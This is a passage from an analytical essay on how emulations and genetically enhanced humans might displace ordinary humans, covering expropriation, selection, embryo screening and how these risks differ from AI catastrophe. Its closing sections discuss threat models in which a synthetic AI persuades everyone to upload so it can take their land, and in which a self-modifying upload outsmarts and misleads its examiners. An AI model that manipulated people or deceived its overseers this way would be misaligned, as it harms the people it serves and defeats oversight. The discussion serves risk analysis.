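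Caplan's main objection is that emulations would experience millennia in one human year, so even a small risk per generation would add up quickly. Assuming each generation has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan puts the chance per human year at about 40%. That figure requires around a hundred generations a year. If emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be 18%, which is still a terrible risk to run every year.

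The calculation assumes that the risk never falls. The risk might fall, because each generation that respects human property makes it more natural for the next to do so. Humans' share of total wealth might also shrink, which would leave less to steal. Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is not a guarantee. He expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two of human time and doesn't claim to know what follows.

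Humans might refuse to share their laws with emulations. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan predicts that most people would not see emulations as human, and that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. Hanson thinks slavery would offer little profit when free workers already earn barely enough to exist. If Caplan is right about slavery, the enslaved emulations would have no property to protect. He still expects them to be harmless, because owners would mostly copy docile people.

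Allocating votes is no easier. If a trillion emulations and eight billion humans each had one vote, humans would cast 0.8% of the votes. The emulations could then legally impose a ruinous tax on idle wealth. Denying emulations the vote would create the clear division between the two groups that makes expropriation easier. Hanson suggested in 1994 that large families of copies could have representatives in legislatures, but this leaves open how much each family's vote should count. If each family had one vote, a few hundred families would be outvoted by eight billion humans, and the emulations would have good reason to revolt.

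### When prices rise

Humans could also keep everything they own and find that it buys less. In 1994 Hanson estimated that very advanced hardware could run an emulation at 260 times human speed on 16 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts. On those figures, the energy in one person's food could run about 1,600 emulations at ordinary human speed. The emulations' employers might easily outbid that person for fuel or farmland.

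How much rising prices would hurt people depends on what they own. Someone with a farm or a power station would get richer, while someone on a fixed pension would be ruined. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider the possibility that limits on land or energy eventually end rapid growth. If that happened in an economy of emulations, dividends would stop rising rapidly just as food became expensive.

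Rural land might stay cheap for a time. In a summary published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

### From poverty to extinction

Poverty alone would not drive humans extinct. Most humans who ever lived were poor by modern standards, but their numbers still grew. Farmers can eat what they grow however low wages fall, and people with land could keep trading with one another even if emulations bought nothing from them. For humans to starve, they would also have to lack access to land, perhaps because they had sold it, couldn't pay the taxes on it or never owned any, and nobody with a surplus would have to be willing to feed them.

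Competition would cause extinction only if it displaced practically everyone. A few thousand rich landowners could keep the species going, as could one government that reserved an island for humans. But the reserve would have to survive many changes of policy among emulations, who might come to see it as a waste of good land.

Low birth rates could end humanity without hunger, but slowly. If each generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would take 23 generations, or about 700 years, to fall below a thousand. Uploading could be faster. Hanson suggests that charity from emulations might focus on offering poor humans the chance to become emulations. If a scan costs less than a lifetime of food, the offer could seem generous, and each person who accepted would leave one fewer biological human. This would resemble Universal Upload, except that people would upload because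 of hunger rather than by free choice.

The Earth might become too hot for humans before any of this happened. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled every month along with Hanson's economy, it would match absorbed sunlight in about 13 months, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. Humans could not survive that on the surface. Emulations would need cooling too, so they would probably slow down or move into space first, but they might tolerate a much hotter planet than humans can. Economic growth could therefore kill people without anyone wanting them dead, much as building cities destroys animal habitats without anyone wanting to harm the animals.

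### What selection could do to the emulations

Even if humans keep their property, the emulations still compete with one another. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) develops the worry behind his 2002 "whimper" into two scenarios.

In the first scenario, uploads learn to separate the parts of a mind and hire them out. An upload that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module and stops maintaining its own. Later it hires modules to put its thoughts into words and to make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually the economy may consist of specialised modules that trade with each other, with nothing left that resembles a person or is conscious.

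In the second scenario, the uploads remain conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. They don't joke, dance, make art or spend time with friends, because a rival that works through those hours can afford more copies of itself. Their work might be monotonous and aimed at tiny gains in some measure of output.

Evolution produced human art and humour, but it might not preserve them among uploads. Bostrom considered the idea that such traits serve as signals that are hard to fake. For example, someone who can waste time on poetry must have ability to spare. He answered that uploads might prove their abilities more efficiently by letting a trusted auditor inspect them, which would make art and humour unnecessary as signals.

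In 1994, Hanson expected a milder version of this. Selection would favour the uploads that earned the best long-term return on their investments, including any investment in leisure. They would lose the "frills" that cost more than they earned but would not become as poor as possible. Some rest is profitable, and in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes, Hanson writes that tired workers recover fast enough that breaks should take up about a tenth of the working day.

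Alexander doubts that even this much would survive. Employers could apply the effects of stimulant drugs to selected parts of an emulated brain, without the damage drugs do to a body. They could also control the brain's reward centre so that workers never wanted to think about anything except their task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this and an economy in which automated companies make goods only for other automated companies.

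This is the more serious form of the worry because employers could select uploads for hard work through trial and error on copies, as Shulman described, without relying on blind evolution.

Competition would eliminate leisure more easily than consciousness. It removes what costs money, so consciousness would disappear only if an unconscious design did the same work for less. If human-level thinking always comes with experience, competition would preserve both. When a reader proposed removing self-awareness from emulations, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working. Bostrom's modules avoid this difficulty because they don't have to amount to a whole mind.

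### How quickly a majority disappears

A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that one type of emulation spends a little on art and grows by 10% per period, while another spends nothing on it and grows by 11%. At the start, 99% of emulations are artistic. After t periods, the number of artistic emulations for each of the others is

99 × (1.10/1.11)ᵗ

For a 99% majority to shrink to 1%, its ratio to the minority must fall from 99 to 1/99, a factor of 9,801. If the majority grows 10% per period and the minority 11%, this takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln(1.11/1.10), or about 1,016 periods.

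| Periods | Artistic emulations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 250 | 91% |
| 508 | 50% |
| 750 | 10% |
| 1,016 | 1% |

The artistic majority hardly seems threatened during the first quarter of the reversal. How long the reversal takes depends on the growth rate. If the artistic emulations double every month, they grow by 10% in about four days, and the reversal takes nearly twelve years. Hanson's era of emulations would end long before then. If the other type grew by 20% per period instead of 11%, the reversal would take 106 periods, or a little over 14 months.

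The number of artistic emulations has not fallen at any point in this example. At these rates it would multiply by about 10⁴² by the thousandth period, which is physically impossible, so growth would have to slow long before then. Artistic emulations would begin to disappear only when room or energy ran out and one type could grow only at the other's expense. If the total were fixed at a million and the same relative advantage continued, the last artistic emulation would be gone after about 2,000 periods.

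The same arithmetic applies to human investors. If humans spend part of their returns while emulations reinvest everything, the human share of wealth shrinks even if every human gets richer. Hanson expected this of people who declined to be copied. Their falling share wouldn't matter much while land and energy were plentiful, but they would struggle to compete for either once growth stopped.

### Global coordination and its dangers

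No single emulation or country can solve this by refusing to compete. Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which kinds of mind prosper. This would require a singleton, such as a world government or a stable alliance of the leading powers. It could tax minds that spend nothing on worthwhile activities and give the money to minds that spend on them.

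In the example above, a tax of only about 9% on the growth of the faster type would remove its advantage and let art survive. But if a place with 1% of the emulations refused to collect the tax and nobody stopped it, its residents would be as numerous as everyone else combined after 508 periods. The tax therefore has to apply everywhere, for as long as competition would otherwise continue.

Somebody would also have to decide which activities count as worthwhile and check who really engages in them. An emulation that cared only about growth might write poems just to qualify for the lower tax, so inspectors would need access to everyone's thoughts to catch it.

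A government with that access and no rivals could easily become the permanent tyranny that Bostrom lists among existential catastrophes. It could also make an honest mistake about what is valuable and enforce it forever, with no foreign country as an example of a successful alternative. It would not end selection entirely, because officials would still compete for promotion, and those who cared only about power might do best.

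In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argues against trying to prove that no later generation of AI will hold values its predecessors dislike. He would instead let older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, under enforceable contracts. This would need much less control over what people think. But if the older generation holds a shrinking share of total wealth, it can buy less loyalty every year, and it still depends on younger generations to enforce the contracts.

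Timing also makes a global policy difficult. Humans and the first emulations would be the most likely to agree on protecting leisure and art, because most of them would still enjoy both, but they would also know the least about which activities competition threatens. If they waited for better evidence, the policy might then need approval from the minds it was meant to restrain.

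## Enhanced human descendants as a threat to other humans

Biologically enhanced people would emerge as rivals much more slowly than emulations, because they could not be copied overnight and each would take about twenty years to grow up. Some writers still think they could cause the extinction of other humans. The best-known version of this argument is in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002), in which three lawyers at American universities proposed an international treaty against human cloning and against genetic changes that children inherit.

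### The argument for a treaty

Annas and colleagues also worried about safety and children's rights, but their argument about the species is separate and fits in a paragraph. It has six steps:

1. Once cloning works, people will alter the cell nucleus before cloning it, to get "better" children.
2. If this succeeds, a new species or subspecies of human will emerge.
3. The new species will probably see ordinary humans as inferior, "even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter".
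4. Ordinary humans may see this coming and kill the posthumans first.
5. Genocide is therefore predictable, whoever starts it, which makes the experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.
6. Scientists can move their laboratories abroad, so only an enforceable international ban would work.

The draft treaty would have made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an embryo deliberately given an inheritable change, and it allowed no reservations.

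Step 1 is outdated because the companies now interested in altering children have skipped cloning, but the argument works equally well if people edit embryos directly.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks because enhancement alone would not necessarily create a new species. Biologists usually define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. A woman with an excellent memory and a life expectancy of 150 could still have children with an unenhanced man. To make her a new species, an engineer would also have to prevent this, perhaps by rearranging her chromosomes, and few parents would pay to limit whom their daughter could have children with.

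Annas and colleagues offer no evidence for step 3 beyond humans' record of mistreating each other. Step 4 also has a timing problem, because the first posthumans would be born as babies and remain children for about two decades. If frightened ordinary humans massacred them in that period, it would be a horrible crime, but the victims would be the new species.

The treaty never came into force. Even a narrower French and German proposal, which covered only cloning, stalled at the United Nations in November 2003. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), 80 countries voted to suspend the talks and 79 to continue.

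### Bostrom's reply

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the passage about slavery and slaughter and rejects it. Bostrom says there is always a risk that one group will decide another is fit to kill, and modern societies have laws and police to prevent this. These institutions already cope with large differences in strength, health and intelligence, so adding some enhanced people at the top of the range need not make them fail.

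Bostrom also doubts that enhanced and unenhanced people would form two separate groups. He expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, which would overlap with unenhanced people. Even today, the tallest 90% of the population could in principle unite and exterminate the shortest 10%. They don't, which suggests that a society can survive even if it contains many groups that could destroy the rest by uniting.

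The example makes a fair point, but height is a very favourable case because tall people don't live in separate neighbourhoods, marry only each other or have their own newspapers. Groups with a shared identity have sometimes tried to exterminate their neighbours, often with the help of the laws and police that Bostrom relies on. The danger from enhanced people therefore seems to depend less on how clever they are than on whether they become a separate people.

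### Silver's genetic castes

Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, expected genetic enhancement to divide humans into two classes that would intermarry less and less until they could no longer have children together. According to Annas and colleagues, Silver considers the technology unstoppable because parents will want a genetic head start for their children, much as they now want early education, and clinics will sell it to them. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), he imagined the United States in 2350, where a "GenRich" tenth of the population runs the economy and the "Naturals" do low-paid work. GM Watch's *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), a hostile account from a campaign group, describes the GenRich as a genetic aristocracy whose ancestors bought their children designer genes.

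This route to a new species is more believable than one that starts in a laboratory, because differences in wealth and snobbery would keep the groups apart. Annas and colleagues dismiss equal access as a remedy, calling it "pie in the sky" when fewer than a tenth of the world's people could get modern medical care. But technologies that start as luxuries often become cheap. If editing an embryo eventually costs less than a year of school, a government might pay for it, and Silver's Naturals would then mostly be people who had refused it.

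### Agar's worry about moral standing

Enhanced people might also sacrifice the rest of us and be right to do so. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, calls beings with a higher moral status than persons "post-persons" and people like us "mere persons".

Many philosophers think there is no such higher status. On their view, anyone who can reason about what to do is a person with full moral status, and reasoning better doesn't raise that status. Agar compares moral status to classes at a language school, where small differences in your Spanish don't change which class you are in, but large ones do. We already recognise three classes, from lowest to highest: rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. Agar thinks there is probably a fourth, because practical reasoning can improve without limit. He doubts we could describe it, since anyone who really understood the reasoning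 it requires would already belong to it.

Agar then assumes that post-persons always behave morally, which makes things worse for mere persons. Most people accept that in a dire emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save many, for example some power plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If post-persons existed, mere persons would be the natural choice to sacrifice. Agar adds what he calls "supreme opportunities", where the sacrifice brings a large benefit instead of preventing a disaster. We don't allow lethal medical experiments on people, however useful they would be, but we do allow them on rhesus monkeys. If we are protected because no one has a higher moral status, we would lose that protection once post-persons existed. Our close relation to post-persons would also make us very suitable subjects for their experiments.

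The victims could complain only about whoever created the post-persons, not about the post-persons themselves. Agar concludes that nobody should risk creating them.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, points out that Agar's evidence comes from animals that humans often mistreat. Beings who never acted wrongly might owe us generous compensation. Douglas also asks us to imagine a god-like observer deciding whether to add persons to a world of animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that adding persons would be wrong, because many would have rich and fulfilling lives. Post-persons might have even better lives.

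Another paper, *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, objects to a similar argument in Agar's book *Humanity's End*. It argues that unenhanced humans have a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing only if those people would wrongfully harm them. That condition seems too strict, since a person can reasonably want to avoid even a justified death.

The weakest part of Agar's case is the step from three levels to a fourth. Three is a small sample, and the same judges ranked every level and put themselves at the top. His main example also wouldn't lead to extinction, because a laboratory that needs human subjects has a reason to keep humans in existence. His worst case, which would lead to extinction, borrows the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that enhanced minds will expand until they use all available matter, which could include our bodies.

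### Four ways for unmodified people to disappear

Murder is potentially the fastest way for enhanced people to drive ordinary humans extinct. A virus that killed ordinary humans would probably kill enhanced people too unless they had protected themselves, a handicap that emulations lack. Many enhanced people would also have unenhanced parents, and affection for them would probably discourage killing.

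Deliberate exclusion means that those in power deny unmodified people something they need to live or have children. Humans have already done this without enhancement. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century. An enhanced majority might require every new embryo to carry an approved set of edits. If the law applied everywhere and nobody evaded it, unmodified humans would die out without any killing, the last of them about 120 years later.

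Outbreeding needs no hostility but takes much longer. Suppose 1% of eight billion people are enhanced, and their numbers grow by 20% per generation while everyone else's fall by 20%. The enhanced become the majority after about 11 generations, or 340 years. The last ordinary person dies after about 102 generations, or 3,100 years. In this example, ordinary people disappear because they have too few children. As with the artistic emulations, the enhanced group's growth harms ordinary people only if the two groups compete, here for land, jobs or spouses.

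Voluntary conversion means that parents choose modified children until no unmodified ones are born. Complete conversion seems unlikely unless somebody forces the last few percent. If nine in ten unmodified couples chose modified children in every generation, eight billion people would have no unmodified descendants after about ten generations, or 300 years. But that rate would probably fall, because the couples who still refused after two centuries would include groups like the Amish, who refuse many technologies and have large families.

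What counts as modified also matters. Suppose 1% of people carry an edit that doesn't affect how many children they have, and people marry at random. Everyone has 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, so after 300 years the chance of having no edited ancestor is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 30,000. Almost everyone would then count as modified if one edited ancestor is enough, but only about 2% would if they have to carry the edit themselves.

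### What happened to the Neanderthals

The disappearance of the Neanderthals is the usual precedent for one kind of human replacing another. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. Higham and colleagues (2014) dated material from 40 sites between Spain and Russia and concluded that the Neanderthals were gone by about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

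Some Neanderthal DNA survives in living people. It makes up about 2% of the DNA of people with ancestry from outside Africa, and a smaller share in most Africans. Different people carry different pieces, and Vernot and Akey (2014) recovered about a fifth of the Neanderthal genome from 665 living people. Seven billion people with 2% each carry as much Neanderthal DNA as 140 million Neanderthals would, which is far more than ever lived at one time. Neanderthals are still extinct, since nobody an anatomist would call a Neanderthal has lived in the past 40,000 years.

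There are several explanations, and they fit different parts of the argument about posthumans:

- *Violence.* A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that may have come from a modern human's spear. It is one rib, and archaeologists have found no site where modern humans clearly massacred Neanderthals.
- *Competition.* Zubrow (1989) calculated that a mortality rate only about 2% higher than modern humans' could have ended the Neanderthals in roughly 30 generations, or a thousand years.
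- *Bad luck in small groups.* Vaesen and colleagues (2019) found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random swings in births and deaths might have been enough, even if modern humans had never competed with them.
- *Migration.* In a model by Kolodny and Feldman (2017), modern humans have no advantage at all and still replace the Neanderthals, because more of them keep arriving from Africa.
- *Absorption.* Neanderthals who had children with modern humans left fewer to have children with each other.

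Changes in climate may have made any of these worse. Nobody knows how much each factor contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, so their extinction isn't proof that a more capable species exterminates a less capable one. But it does show that one species may be able to replace another without hating it or having much of an advantage over it.

Neanderthals are also a poor model for ordinary humans today. There were probably only tens of thousands of them, scattered in small bands, whereas there are eight billion of us. A population our size that shrank by 2% per generation would take about 34,000 years to die out. Modern humans also arrived among the Neanderthals as strangers, while the first enhanced people would be born to ordinary parents and go to school with ordinary children.

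Interbreeding may be the most useful part of the comparison. Neanderthals and modern humans could still have fertile children together after being largely separate for around half a million years. Silver's two classes would have been separate for only a few centuries, so without deliberate engineering they would almost certainly remain one species, however they viewed each other.

### What parents can buy now

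Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos. A clinic usually produces several, and a company reads the DNA of each and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small genetic effects on a trait. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus Genomics offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predictions of traits such as intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that a rival, Herasight, screens for health risks, height, longevity and IQ.

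In September 2026, Nucleus announced that its newest model could separate the best and worst of ten embryos by 14 IQ points. The gain for parents is half of that, because without selection they would get an average embryo. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) gives the company's figures as about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

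The new figures follow from a simple formula:

gain = E × r × σ

E is how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 1.16 for five. The correlation between the score and actual ability among siblings is r, and σ is the spread of ability among siblings. Nucleus says its score explains 19% of the variation between siblings, so r is about 0.44. If σ is 10.6 points, which assumes that half of all variation in IQ occurs within families, the gain from ten embryos is

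1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6 ≈ 7 points.

More embryos would help surprisingly little. With a hundred, E rises only to 2.51 and the gain to about 12 points.

These gains are predictions, and nobody has yet tested a generation of selected children. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* argues that many supposedly genetic effects in such scores reflect where people live and how well off they are. This is less of a problem for Nucleus's figure, because the company tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, who grow up in the same home. The article's other criticism, that scores work poorly for people without European ancestry, still applies because all of those siblings had European ancestry.

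A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine has concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening.

### Heritable editing and the law

A few companies want to edit embryos, which could add genetic variants that selection can't because it only chooses from what the parents already have. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics in New York, which is testing gene editors on cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says the company only wants to prevent disease, but Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks such companies are really in the business of "baby improvement". Preventive, in San Francisco,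 is working on the same technology. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio as another such company, and reports that Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March after a dispute between its founders.

In 2018, Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, and he went to prison for three years. The older method he used, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, which can make an embryo lose a whole chromosome. Base editing changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report, describes two teams that have tried base editing on early human embryos, with much more precise results. It also reports that about 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos.

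The law seems to be getting stricter in some places. US law prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering such a trial, though Tie hopes to persuade Congress to change this. In July 2026, Japan passed criminal penalties for transferring edited embryos to the womb, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News (*Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*). The penalties take effect in July 2027, and basic research remains legal. The legal scholar Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with weaker rules. Annas and colleagues wanted their treaty to close this gap.

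Correcting one letter of DNA can prevent a disease such as sickle cell, but it would do very little for intelligence. If a typical variant adds a fifth of an IQ point, ten perfect edits add two points, which is less than parents may get by choosing among five embryos. Gene editing also requires knowing which variant causes the effect. A polygenic score can work well enough using a variant that has no effect itself but usually sits near the one that does, but copying that variant into an embryo would achieve nothing.

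### Brain implants

Implants could in principle enhance people who are already adults, but so far they mostly restore lost abilities. Card and colleagues (2024) described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy, at around 32 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. By January 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink had enrolled 21 people, most of them with paralysis, in trials of a device that lets them control computers by thought.

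No implant has made a healthy person more intelligent, and a healthy person can already control a computer quite well by hand. Implants also aren't inherited. People with implants would have children without them, who could decide at eighteen whether to get one.

### Why change by generations is slow

Suppose a family takes Nucleus's figures at face value and picks the best of ten embryos in every generation. If its members marry only people from families that do the same, each generation gains another 7 points. If they marry ordinary people, each child starts with only half of the selected parent's advantage:

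next advantage = (current advantage ÷ 2) + 7

| Generation | Year of birth, counting from the first | Advantage if they marry each other | Advantage if they marry outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 21 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 90 | 28 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 120 | 35 | 13.6 |

The family that marries outsiders never gets past 14 points. A separate caste therefore needs technology and strict marriage rules that several generations obey. The figures in the column for families that marry each other are also optimistic, because a score built from data on today's population may predict badly for people unlike anyone in it.

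The effect on a whole country would be smaller still. IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, according to Undark. If all the parents who used IVF had chosen the best of ten embryos, the average IQ of that year's babies would have risen by about 0.2 points.

Learning from mistakes is also slow. Someone who edits an embryo for wisdom has to wait decades to find out whether it worked, while someone who alters an emulation can see the result the same day and delete the emulation if the change fails, which can't be done with a person.

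A laboratory might speed this up by selecting the embryo with the best score, turning its cells into eggs and sperm, combining these into new embryos and repeating the process. In a 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of picking the best of ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points within a single human generation. The method needs human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Researchers have made mouse eggs and sperm this way, but have not yet used the technique to produce a human baby. The method would also rely on the score at values far higher than any person has ever had.

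### What a small group could do sooner

Bostrom conceded that a single radically enhanced being, or a small group of them, might be able to take over the planet, and gave a superintelligent machine as his example. He thought this unlikely in the near future.

The first obstacle to biologically enhanced humans becoming a threat is that there are already so many clever people. If we apply the usual IQ scale to the whole world, about 11 million people score above 145. A dictator who secretly raised a thousand children with scores of 145 would increase that number by less than a hundredth of one percent. The children would matter only if they were far outside the present range or worked together unusually well, and genes can't guarantee that kind of cooperation.

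Enhanced humans would also arrive late. If an enhancement project began in 2030, the oldest of them would turn twenty in the 2050s, and by then they are unlikely to be the most capable minds on Earth.

A small group could still do terrible damage with a biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates, had plenty of money and tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s. Those attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. More able people might have succeeded. Inherited resistance to a pathogen could also protect the attackers who released it. He Jiankui was trying to give the first gene-edited babies resistance to HIV. But a secret vaccine would protect unenhanced attackers just as well, without a twenty-year wait for edited children to grow up. The danger is mostly the existing one of biological terrorism, made somewhat worse by the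 attackers' greater ability.

Drugs, implants and close work with AI are much more likely to give a small group an early advantage, because they can enhance adults who already have money, laboratories and friends in government.

Bostrom would require anyone who creates a being with such powers to make sure that it has humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. This would be very difficult with embryos. A polygenic score for cruelty would be a rough guide at best, like the score for intelligence, and a regime that wanted to use the children to take power might select for cruelty.

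## What separates these risks from AI catastrophe

A genetically enhanced dictator is clearly not a rogue AI, but emulations are harder to classify. If a mind running in a data centre seized control of a power grid, the people affected might not know whether it was a copy of somebody's brain or a synthetic AI, and some minds would not clearly be either.

The line between these risks and AI catastrophe could depend on where the mind came from, what it values, what it runs on (its substrate), or who does the harm. Six awkward cases show how well each criterion works.

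- *Edited Emulation*: a company scans an accountant, then alters her emulation thousands of times until it cares about nothing except output.
- *Inaccurate Emulation*: the scan misses a lot, and engineers fill the gaps with guesses until the emulation can hold down a job.
- *Neuromorphic AI*: engineers borrow the brain's way of learning but copy nobody.
- *Imitator*: developers train a model on everything one man has written and said, until his friends can't tell the two apart.
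- *Merged Human*: a woman keeps her brain but hands most of her planning to a synthetic AI connected to it.
- *Persuasive AI*: a synthetic AI builds emulations and persuades everyone to upload.

The table shows which side of the line each case falls on. "AI" here means synthetic AI.

| Case | Origin | Values | Substrate | Who does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited Emulation | Posthuman | AI | AI | The emulation or its editors |
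| Inaccurate Emulation | Mostly posthuman | Unclear | AI | The emulation |
| Neuromorphic AI | AI | AI, unless training gave it human values | AI | The AI |
| Imitator | AI | Posthuman, while the imitation holds | AI | The model |
| Merged Human | Both | Posthuman at first | Both | The woman, the AI or both |
| Persuasive AI | AI, but the survivors are posthuman | Depends on its goals | AI | The AI |

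Substrate, the physical material a mind runs on, is the least useful test, because it would classify even a perfect emulation of a human brain as AI. It still matters for practical questions, such as whether cutting the electricity would stop an attack.

Asking who did the harm often leaves us with another classification problem. If the edited emulation seized a rival's factories, we would still have to decide whether the emulation counted as posthuman or AI. The question is more useful when several minds are involved. If the company ordered the seizure, the culprits are ordinary humans. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human misuse may begin with a system working as intended. Some disasters have no culprit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent causes it.

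Values matter more for safety, but they are a poor way to distinguish posthuman successors from AI. An emulation of a tyrant would have human values, and a synthetic AI might have much kinder ones. Values can also change, so a mind could move between the two categories several times without anyone being able to tell.

Origin is the best basis for classifying minds, because later edits can't change it. But the more someone edits an emulation, the less its origin helps predict how it will behave. After thousands of changes, the accountant's emulation is still posthuman, but her good character before the scan is almost no evidence of how it will behave. It seems sensible to classify minds by origin and to choose precautions by how much we know about their present values.

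### Minds near the border

Inaccurate emulations might be common. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom expected a cruder form of emulation to arrive before a faithful one, and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Wiley (2019) reports a similar worry from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two organisations that work on existential risk. He suggested that there may be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage.

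An emulation's behavior depends partly on how engineers fill the gaps in their knowledge of the brain. Suppose they can copy a man's wiring but don't know how his synapses change when he learns, so they install a learning rule from machine learning that performs just as well. The emulation may behave exactly like him for the first minute, but after a year, a process that never existed in his brain will have shaped much of what it knows and wants. It is still mostly posthuman by origin, but the more it learns, the harder it becomes to predict its behavior from the man's character.

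If a human merges with an AI, whether the risk counts as a posthuman risk or an AI risk depends on which part is in control. For example, a woman might want to cancel a plan when the AI connected to her brain calculates that she should continue. It might be hard to tell which of them controls the decision, because an AI that handles most of her planning could also influence what she wants. If the AI has bad goals, connecting it to a brain doesn't fix them.

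Human extinction through AI persuasion needs two labels, one for its cause and one for its outcome. Suppose a synthetic AI wants people's land for solar panels, so it advertises a wonderful life in software, and within fifty years everyone has accepted. This is an AI catastrophe by cause, if it is a catastrophe, because the AI was pursuing its own ends. It is a posthuman replacement by outcome, because posthumans remain and biological humans don't. Emulations could also cause an AI catastrophe, if a team of emulated engineers carelessly built a synthetic AI that killed everyone, including them.

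### Keeping good motives and creating them

Developers of synthetic AI face the alignment problem, which is how to make a system's goals match what people want. Their systems don't start with human goals, whereas an emulation starts with a full set of human motives. The makers of an emulation instead have to choose a decent person, copy her accurately and avoid corrupting the copy afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with today's opaque methods would kill everyone, thinks this is an important difference. He discussed it with Sandberg and two transhumanists, Max More and Natasha Vita-More, in a Human+ AI Project conversation on January 9, 2026. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the event, Yudkowsky had "some hope" for making humans more intelligent, because many humans start out friendly and it is possible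 to tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked. Getting a young AI to say the right things, he argued, is much weaker evidence that it will still be on our side when it is far more intelligent than we are.

Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one member of the group, observe what changed, and carefully work up to superintelligence, or at least far enough to solve the alignment problem. Sandberg said that emulations would keep human quirks and human alignment "at least initially".

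The hundred uploads would be much safer than Bostrom's lone egoist, which improves itself with nobody watching. But small losses could still add up. If each round of changes preserved 99% of an upload's trustworthiness, each version would look almost the same as the last, but only 37% would be left after 100 rounds. The group would therefore have to compare every version with the original as well as with the previous one. The upload being examined would also be more intelligent than its examiners, and might know what they hoped to see.

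*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), gives other reasons for doubt. Modified emulations might be hard to predict, whereas engineers can design an AI to be understandable. Copying someone's values might also require a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work, so a firm that wanted an emulated accountant might stop improving the scan once the emulation could do the accounts, even if it did not yet have the original accountant's values.

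A model trained to imitate humans might acquire human motives without a brain scan. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation.

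A reader on an online forum objected that nobody has been able to take over the world, so the fact that no human has done it is little evidence about who would if they could. This reader thought that at least 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they had the chance. Another reader replied that people lose interest in more wealth once they are rich, and that many imitators would compete with each other, so none would get so far ahead.

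The objection weakens the claim about takeover but leaves most of the claim about extinction intact, and this is also true for emulations. An emulation should still be more reliable than an imitator in a situation the original person never faced. It would respond using a copy of that person's brain, while the imitator would have to extrapolate from a record of what the person said and did.

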